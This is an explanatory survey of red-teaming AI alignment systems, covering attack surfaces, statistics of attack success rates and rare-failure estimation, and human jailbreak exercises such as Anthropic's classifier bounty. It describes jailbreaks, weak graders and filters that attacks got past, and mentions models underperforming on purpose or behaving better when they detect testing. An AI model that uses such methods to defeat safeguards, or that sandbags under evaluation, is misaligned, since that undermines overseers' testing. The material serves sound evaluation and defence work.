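# Continuous red-teaming of AI alignment systems and the knowledge they rely on

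## What red teams test, and who does the testing

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking or stress-testing a system, with its owner's knowledge or in the public interest, to find its faults before someone else does. Armies did it first, and computer security specialists took it up in the second half of the twentieth century. It has since become a standard part of testing at companies that build large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text to write replies). These companies need to test more than the model, because a company that offers one to the public also uses written rules, filters, monitors, reference documents and release tests, and any of these can fail while the others work as designed.

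### Where the practice comes from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. Red teams were meant to challenge their own institution's assumptions by "thinking like the enemy", a phrase that *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) repeats.

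People inside a chain of command are badly placed to do that. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the US Secretary of Defense, lists the usual ways in which red teams fail. The bureaucracy takes control of the team, or the team tries to guess what its sponsor wants to hear. A team can also be so far removed from decision-making that nobody acts on its findings. The review therefore calls for red teams to be both independent and accountable. Its best example is a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for weaknesses in the country's missile submarines. The programme's staff had detailed access to the submarine programme and answered to a senior official outside that programme's management who could order corrections. The review's cautionary example is Millennium Challenge 2002, a large war game that organisers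 had billed as an experiment with some free play for the opposing force. According to the review, they controlled events so tightly that free play was impossible.

Computer security arrived at the same arrangement through break-ins. Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, described the "tiger teams" that tested supposedly secure computers for the US Air Force. Team members logged in as ordinary users with limited access and tried to reach information closed to them. In every test Schell took part in, they found serious weaknesses within hours or days. After a tiger team broke into a Pentagon system, some advocates argued that government designers who understood security better would avoid such flaws. An organisation that handled intelligence data then spent considerable effort repairing essentially the same system and was confident of the result, but the tiger team easily got round the repairs.

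### What there is to attack

The *alignment architecture* of a language model is everything that keeps it behaving as intended: written rules, training, filters, monitors and human review. Developers combine these parts because none is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. The *knowledge base* is the stored text that the model or its overseers rely on. It includes the written rules, the training data, any documents the system searches before it answers, and the memory that an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) keeps between tasks. The *validation pipeline* is the process that leads to a decision about the model: test cases, a harness to run them, a grader to mark the answers, a threshold and a person's sign-off.

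Suppose a health company offers the public a medical advice assistant. Its written rules require it to send anyone with chest pain to the emergency services and never to recommend more than the maximum dose of a drug. A red team would look for situations that the rules leave open, such as a parent asking about a child when the rules give only adult doses. Safety training is supposed to turn the rules into habits by rewarding the model for answers that follow them. The red team would check whether those habits hold in English but weaken in a language that the training examples hardly covered. An output filter, a small program that checks the model's answers, blocks any that contain a dose above the limit. It might catch an overdose given in milligrams but miss the same overdose in teaspoons.

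The assistant also bases its answers on clinical guidelines that it searches for in a store. One possible fault is that the store still contains a guideline the health authority has withdrawn. Finally, there is the release test, in which a second language model grades the assistant's answers to 500 questions. Release requires a score of at least 99 per cent and the medical director's signature. A red team might discover that the grader passes any answer that advises the user to see a doctor, regardless of the dose given in the previous sentence.

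Some faults appear only when someone tests the parts together. Suppose the authority has halved the maximum dose of a painkiller, but the store still holds the old guideline. The company also used that guideline to create the filter's table of limits and the answer key for the release test. The assistant then recommends the old dose, the filter lets it through and the grader marks it correct. The patient takes twice the safe amount even though every part works as designed. Attacking the model alone would not reveal the error, because it lies in the guideline that all the safeguards depend on.

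This is why several writers want red teams to test more than the model. After a workshop of academics, officials and company staff, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that most exercises test a model in isolation, even though an application can also fail when it exchanges data with other services. Majumdar and colleagues distinguish red-teaming the model from red-teaming the system. They want system red-teaming to start at the system's inception, when a team can still ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and to continue until the system is retired.

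### How it differs from benchmarks, probing, review and audit

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It is useful because every model gets the same questions. A red-teamer uses each answer to choose what to try next, so red teaming is better at finding unexpected faults but harder to repeat exactly. For the medical assistant, a benchmark might be a thousand questions from a pharmacy examination. A red team would start with a harmful answer and look for a way to make the assistant give it.

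OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also distinguishes red-teaming from the three kinds of work the company does with outside assessors. These are methodology reviews, probing by subject-matter experts, and independent evaluations, in which other organisations apply their own methods to a capability such as cyberattack. OpenAI defines red-teaming as work that stress-tests specific safeguards in detail and supplies data for new evaluations.

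Two OpenAI cases show the difference. For expert probing, the company gave biology specialists a "helpful-only" model to test with their own scenarios. The model was trained to answer every request, so it had no safeguards for them to break. The specialists scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. For a methodology review, OpenAI asked outside assessors to check how it had estimated the worst uses of gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. OpenAI's staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, an expensive experiment that few outsiders could have repeated. The assessors reviewed the methods and results over several weeks, and OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations.

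An audit is broader still. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor of the health company would ask whether it ran the release test before each update, and what happened on the day the assistant scored 98 per cent. The auditor may use red-team findings as part of the evidence.

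Practitioners do not keep to these distinctions. Participants in CSET's workshop broadly agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but people often use the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which tries to find out what a model can do at all. OpenAI's usage has shifted. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published seven months before the company's page on external testing, counted experts who probe a model for unexpected behaviour as red-teamers. Being told that a company has "red-teamed" a model is therefore of little use without knowing what the testers attacked and what resources they had.

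### How attacks become a number

Many red teams report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the notation for jailbreaks, which are attacks that try to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Let $L$ be the target system and $\phi$ its settings. An attack $\tau$ rewrites a harmful request $P_i$, the system answers, and a judge $J$ returns 1 if the answer meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. With one attempt at each of $n$ requests, the rate is

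$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\phi);\,P_i\big).$$

If testers attack the medical assistant 200 times and the judge marks 12 answers as dangerous, the rate is 6 per cent.

The judge is the validation pipeline's *grader*, the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Its verdict substitutes for an ideal one that testers seldom have, such as the considered opinion of a panel of physicians on every answer. In automated red-teaming the judge is usually a model. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the typical set-up as an attacking model, a judging model and a target.

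The settings $\phi$ include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the degree of randomness in the model's choice of words. They are part of the *harness*, the full set of prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a model runs in a test. A harness that leaves out the assistant's guideline store tests a different product from the one patients use. A new grader or harness can change the rate while the model stays the same, so Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of such rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them.

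### Four positions for a tester

An *internal red team* consists of the developer's own employees. They can see whatever management opens to them, potentially including training data, unreleased versions, filter code and past incidents, and they can attack a design before anyone has built it. However, they are not independent of the developer. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes impartial assessors as people who do not assess their own work or act as management or employees of the organisation they serve. A salaried red team fails the last condition. The catalogue still allows internal penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and leaves the necessary degree of independence to a risk assessment. A company can also adopt the Navy's solution and have the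 team report to someone whose launch date does not depend on the result.

The developer decides what external testers under contract can see. By default, OpenAI gives them models that are ready for public release or intended for it, and it grants more access where the evaluation requires it. Before the release of GPT-5, some organisations received early versions, and testers in biosafety and cybersecurity had the model both with and without its safeguards. Having both helps testers distinguish what the model can do from what the safeguards stop. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning traces, the working it writes out before an answer, to look for signs of deliberate underperformance. All external testers under contract sign non-disclosure agreements, whose terms affect what the public later learns. For GPT-4o, OpenAI used more than 100 external red-teamers who together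 spoke 45 languages, a range few internal teams could match.

An *embedded assessor* also comes from outside but works within the developer's premises and systems. Brundage and colleagues propose that some members of an audit team examine the most sensitive material on site, under a restrictive agreement. The proposed access includes model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. An embedded assessor could watch the validation pipeline run and learn which test cases were dropped and why. In the medical example, the assessor has a fair chance of noticing that the filter and the answer key come from the same old guideline. The risk of capture presumably grows the longer the assessor stays.

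Members of the public who test a system uninvited can see the released product and whatever the developer has published. The Defense Science Board called this "free red teaming" and cited physicist Theodore Postol's analysis of photographic and other evidence on how Patriot missiles performed in the 1991 Gulf War. AI companies partly invite such work through bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. Someone who gets the medical assistant to give a dangerous dose can show that it happened, but not which layer failed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes that specialists broadly support large public exercises, but that there have been few attempts to run them.

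Giving a red team more access does not always make it more useful. For years, the US missile defence programme asked small groups of young officers and civilian engineers to defeat American defences with ordinary workshop tools and no classified information. Several of their devices worked in flight tests, though the Defense Science Board doubted that these successes had much effect on the programme. The Board treated access as a deliberate choice by the organiser, who can use insiders to learn what is wrong or outsiders to learn what a stranger could exploit.

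### What makes testing continuous

A red-team exercise tests a system at one moment, but these systems keep changing. The developer may replace the model, somebody may add documents to the store, the assistant may gain a tool for booking appointments, or an outsider may publish a new kind of attack. Testing is continuous when changes like these set off another round and each round's findings lead to repairs and new tests, even if there are pauses between rounds. NIST explains "continuous" as often enough to support decisions about risk, and lists the monitoring of changes among its requirements. OpenAI says that red-team assessments may recur periodically or follow changes in infrastructure, application code or threats, and that findings often lead to retraining, revised instructions or new safeguards in the product. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions of validity to each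 audit finding, so that it lapses once its assumptions no longer hold.

Systems should be tested again after repairs, because repairs can create new flaws. Multics was the best-designed system that Schell and the tiger team had met. Its maker, Honeywell, produced a new version that corrected every implementation flaw they had reported, but they broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had created. Majumdar and colleagues ask organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has caused no new problem. At the health company this would mean deleting the withdrawn guideline, rebuilding the filter's table and the answer key from a current source, adding the painkiller question to the release test, and then attacking the repaired assistant again. Software can repeat the old attacks with little effort after every update. Some of the testers should be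 new, since in Schell's experience new people tended to find holes even where earlier teams had found all they could.

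## What a red-team result can prove

After the health company repairs its assistant, a red team may attack it again and find nothing. The assistant may be safe, or the attacks may have been too few or too weak to expose a fault. Statistics can help distinguish these explanations if the testers know how many independent attempts they made and how good those attempts were at finding faults.

### No failures in 520 prompts

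Suppose that every prompt has the same unknown probability $p$ of producing a dangerous answer, and that one outcome has no bearing on the next. The probability that $n$ prompts produce no dangerous answer is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

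The approximation is called the *rule of three* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about one failure in 174 prompts. A model that fails once in 200 prompts would still answer all 520 safely about 7 per cent of the time.

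The rule comes from medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces it to 1975. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. A red team with weak attacks therefore gets the same 0.57 per cent as a skilled one, although its figure applies only to weak attacks.

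The rule also does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 0.57 per cent. That claim needs a prior, meaning a view of the likely rates before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting all the available information into the prior, partly because supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results. After 520 clean prompts, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an upper limit of 0.57 per cent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, gives about 0.37 per cent.

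### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes account of the quality of the attacks by comparing two hypotheses: the model is unsafe, or it is acceptable. Let $q_1$ be the probability that one trial finds harm in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. If $n$ independent trials find nothing, the *likelihood ratio* is

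$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

The likelihood ratio $\Lambda_0$ is the probability of a clean result from an unsafe model divided by the probability of a clean result from an acceptable one. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of one half halves them, which counts as one bit of evidence.

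Kaur considers a 520-prompt test in which an unsafe model would fail on 0.1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05 per cent. The unsafe model has a 59 per cent chance of passing without a failure and the acceptable model a 77 per cent chance. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, or 0.38 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. Someone who began with even odds would still put the probability that the model is unsafe at 44 per cent after it passed.

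Suppose an expert runs one attack campaign, adapting each probe to the previous answer, and that such a campaign would find harm in 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. That is 3.17 bits of evidence from a single trial, enough to lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. It would take about 4,400 of the fixed prompts in the previous case to provide as much evidence.

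A campaign's value depends on the gap between its success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. A single attack success rate does not show how large that gap is. An attack that succeeds against 90 per cent of both groups has a likelihood ratio of 1, so neither its success nor its failure helps to classify the model. If the rates are 90 and 85 per cent, five failed campaigns provide 2.92 bits, less than one failed campaign of the sharper kind. An attack that gets every medical assistant on the market to name a lethal dose exposes a weakness they all share, but a hospital could not use it to choose between them.

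The *evidential ceiling* is Kaur's term for the most that any one result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring result is no failures, so the ceiling on reassurance is how far that result shifts the odds at the largest $n$ the budget allows. Reformatting or re-aggregating the results afterwards cannot raise this ceiling. Using a grader that also flags borderline answers can, because it raises the failure rate being tested, but the conclusion then covers borderline answers too.

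### What counts as one trial

The exponent $n$ counts independent trials, and testers can easily inflate it. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each chosen based on the last answer, has run one trial. The probes share the expert's ideas and blind spots, so if the expert's approach is wrong for this model, all hundred are likely to fail. Kaur counts a second trial only if the team restarts the campaign from the beginning with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over.

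Published figures can leave it unclear what was counted. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Kaur calculates a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent for the share of prompts that lead to such a response. But users receive individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to work out how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

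The formula also requires a value for $q_1$, which testers cannot measure on the model under test because they do not know whether that model is unsafe. They need a *positive control*, a model known to have the fault, to measure how often their procedure finds it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the resulting rate. Researchers can also create controls by planting flaws in models.

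A small number of control runs leaves much uncertainty about $q_1$. If ten independent campaigns against a positive control find the fault nine times, the best estimate of $q_1$ is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent lower limit is only about 61 per cent. At that limit, with $q_0$ still at 10 per cent, one clean campaign provides about 1.2 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. The measured $q_1$ is too high if the target recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, while the control does not.

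Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1990s. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) asked whether a long run of successful tests means that a program has few faults or that the testing is ineffective. Their answer relied on *testability*, roughly how likely a faulty program is to fail a test, which corresponds to $q_1$. They also found that making faults easier to trigger improves the evidence from a clean test, but any fault that survives will then cause failures more often in use. If a program is too complex to be fault-free, increasing its testability can leave users with less reason to trust it, even after it passes the tests.

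### Prompts that resemble one another

Independence can also fail in a fixed set of prompts. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, changing only the drug or the patient's age. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra version adds less information than a new kind of prompt would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If the average template supplies $m$ prompts and the correlation between outcomes within a template is $\rho$, then

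$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 50 templates, with 20 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template. The denominator is 2.9, so the prompts give about as much information as 345 independent ones (1,000 / 2.9). With perfect correlation, they would be equivalent to 50 independent prompts, one for each template.

The effective number is only a rough guide to the upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Treating the 1,000 prompts as independent gives a limit of 0.30 per cent, and putting the effective number, 345, into the rule of three gives 0.87 per cent. Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial distribution, in which each template has its own failure rate. For the same 1,000 prompts, that model gives a limit of about 0.55 per cent, which is lower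 than the rule-of-three estimate but still nearly twice the limit that assumes independence.

When a benchmark's questions are related, its score can be much less certain than the number of questions suggests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) for Anthropic models on three such benchmarks. Accounting for the relationships between questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, DROP's questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions. The corrections are well established. *evalci*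 (2026), a software library that applies them to language-model tests, describes all its routines as decades old.

### How many trials a claim needs

Kaur works backward from the likelihood ratio to find how many independent prompts a model would have to handle without a failure to support a given claim. The table assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Claim after a clean result | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
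|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Odds of "unsafe" halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of "unsafe" fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of "unsafe" fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

When the failure rate is ten times lower, a test needs about ten times as many prompts to provide the same evidence. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts, a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts is enough to cut the odds that the model is unsafe tenfold. If it fails once in 1,000, the same result does not halve them. A developer who can run at most 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds for failures rarer than about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks are adequate for common harms, but that developers should stop asking for larger ones and look for other evidence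 when the harm is rare and catastrophic.

How far the odds must shift depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, and the odds begin even, the policy that does the least harm on average is to release only after the odds that the model is unsafe have fallen a hundredfold. A regulator who accepts that estimate would need the bottom row of the table.

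Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about conventional software. They argued that no available method could show that complex software met civil aviation's standard of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Debugging also brought diminishing returns, because common faults appear first. In one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

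Repairs increase the amount of testing required. Bertolino and Strigini expect testing to start over after any fix to a highly critical program, with the count of clean trials reset to zero. The same problem arises when a developer retrains a language model every few weeks. Counting a clean test of the March version towards the April version assumes that the update did not make the model worse, and the developer would have to justify that assumption.

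### What a single failure can settle

Suppose the health company claims that its assistant *cannot* recommend a lethal dose. If a red team gets it to do so twice with the same attack, the claim is false. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the procedure would report such a finding by mistake. With a 1 per cent risk of error, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds against the claim by 100. A clean result barely changes the odds, because an assistant that fails very rarely would almost always pass too. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly describe some red-teaming as an "existence proof", useful for the examples it finds even if nobody measures a rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources, so finding no risks does not show that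 the risks are low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a test can miss when it takes only one answer to each request. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they took one answer to each, always using the model's most probable next word, the model answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0 per cent of the requests produced at least one answer that an automated judge marked harmful. With that many answers, the judge has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of the requests that never produced harm, so somebody should check the flagged answers before calling any of them a failure.

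A single failure is much weaker evidence about how *often* a model fails. When Kaur compares an unsafe failure rate of 0.1 per cent with an acceptable rate of 0.05 per cent, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by only 1.54. When the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, one failure favours the acceptable model, because an unsafe one would fail about five times on average. Kaur says that at those rates a run with no failures carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, and presents this as a case of the run with no failures being the stronger result. The arithmetic is correct, but both results favour the acceptable model. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate twice the acceptable one, one failure favours "unsafe" and is still weaker evidence than a run with no failures only when the unsafe rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent.

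### When two success rates are comparable

Developers and researchers often use attack success rates to rank models or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and set two conditions for comparing rates. The probabilities must be answers to the same question, which they call conceptual coherence, and the rates must measure those probabilities accurately, which they call measurement validity. A medical trial would lack conceptual coherence if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

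Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known jailbreak study had compared two attacks on the same model using different numbers of answers per request. The older attack had one answer and a reported success rate of 31 per cent. The new attack had 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising, and a reported success rate of 89 per cent. If each answer has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98 per cent. The researchers also took the plain requests from another large comparison and put each one 50 times to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. At least one answer succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88 per cent, although with a different judge.

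In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two attacks on a model called Vicuna reversed when they changed how many answers each could draw. An attack that rewrites requests beat one that uses fictional scenarios by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers and the other only one. When each could draw at most five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The test used only 50 requests, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

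Converting a one-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate requires knowing how the risk is spread over the requests. If a model fails on 1 per cent of first attempts and every request carries that same risk, 100 attempts at each will succeed on 63 per cent of requests. But if one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the figure stays at 1 per cent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each request its own probability of success, drawn from a beta distribution.

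Attack success rates that are meant to measure the same thing may still be inaccurate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80 per cent of the answers from each. The measured rates average 46 and 60 per cent because the judge misses more real successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. The requests can also be flawed. The researchers examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

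Even with perfect measurement, comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that if an old model fails 1 per cent of the time and a new one 0.5 per cent, a test with 520 prompts has only a 23 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An 80 per cent chance requires about 3,700 prompts per model. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each question, which removes some of the noise when the same questions are hard for both models.

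### Where Kaur's argument is open to attack

Kaur claims no mathematical novelty and traces the central bound to a 1983 medical paper. The practical advance is a table that a developer can consult before running a test. The inputs are less secure because published failure rates for leading models are sparse, so Kaur assumes rates of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 and a twofold gap between unsafe and acceptable models. The figures of 90 and 10 per cent for an expert campaign are illustrative and do not describe any real red team.

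The rate $q_0$ is particularly hard to estimate. Estimating it requires running the procedure on models known to be acceptable, and nobody can certify a model as acceptable without first solving the problem the test is meant to address. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for $q_0$, which gives a cautious estimate of how much evidence a clean result provides. But if the limit is close to $q_1$, a clean result will appear to provide almost no evidence, whether or not the attack is good.

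All these calculations cover only the prompts the testers chose. A model could pass every test prompt and fail constantly on a kind of request they left out. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison does not show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

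The most serious challenge comes from adaptive search. Kaur's table assumes that the number of trials must grow in proportion to the rarity of the failure, and Kaur names a search method that escapes this as the finding that would move the bound. Some methods now do so under restricted conditions. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*: they draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correct for having made harm more likely. If the altered version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. With $k$ sampled answers $x_i$ and a judge $h$ that returns 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

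$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

This matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough for harms with a probability of around one in 10,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated much rarer events by training the altered version to produce them. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with the training included. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the extra training. They pause the model partway through its answers, copy the beginnings that look likely to end in harm and discard some of the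 common ones. They weight each copy so that the final estimate is correct on average.

These results weaken Kaur's bound for a tester who has access to the model's internals and wants to estimate its failure rate on one prompt. Even with small models and events whose true probability they could check, Yang and colleagues' estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 16. The estimate may be far too low if the altered model misses one of the ways harm can happen. Knowing the risk of one prompt also does not establish the risk of another, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

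In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address variation between prompts. They measure the probability that each prompt will lead to harm, rather than only whether it did, so even a prompt that caused no harm in testing is informative. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test to show how the highest risk grows with the number of prompts, and extend it. From 900 prompts they forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did, so it cannot reveal the risk from an attacker who invents a new kind.

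## Exercises with human attackers

To find new kinds of attack, developers often invite people to try to break their systems. The organiser's decisions about whom to invite, what to ask of them, how much to pay and when to stop all affect what the attackers find.

### From crowdworkers to prize contests

In one of the first large exercises, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked crowdworkers in broad terms to make models behave badly. They collected about 40,000 attacks on models with up to 52 billion parameters, and sorted the attacks by theme afterwards. They found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew. Anthropic has since switched to selecting attackers from applicants, giving them a fixed list of forbidden questions and paying them by result.

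In August 2023 the AI Village, a group within the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, held a public challenge in which visitors took short turns attacking chatbots from several developers. Online contests that run for weeks and pay prizes have largely replaced it, and many target AI agents.

OpenAI's 2024 paper on external red-teaming, by Ahmad and colleagues, was a guide for organisers that covered the team's make-up and the access and guidance its members receive. The company's 2025 page on external testing has replaced it as a description of current practice. OpenAI now also sponsors public contests.

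### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Constitutional classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One filter reads the user's request and another reads the answer as the model writes it. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single attack patterns that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype by offering a bounty to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak.

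About 800 people applied, mostly through a public announcement. An Anthropic model scored most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and the company invited 405 people. Of these, 183 counted as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the filters blocked them at least three times. Each participant received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a description of how the filters worked. They had to find one attack that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten in detail.

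A language model graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Only four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different list of ten could have produced a different result.

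Anthropic summarised the effort as more than 3,000 hours, a cautious figure based on a rough estimate. The researchers inferred working time from usage logs and calibrated it with 69 participants' reports of their own hours. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

The prototype resisted these attacks but refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent. The bounty participants never attacked that version, and Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automated attacks concerning chemical weapons. The thousands of hours of human attacks and the small rise in refusals therefore belong to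 different systems, and it would be a mistake to combine them.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader immediately told participants whether they had passed. Together, the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats.

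Nobody cleared all eight levels of Anthropic's demonstration in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody cleared every level. Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day and eventually paid the four participants $55,000. Because it introduced the prizes partway through, the results do not show whether money or practice explains the later successes.

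### Later bounty rounds

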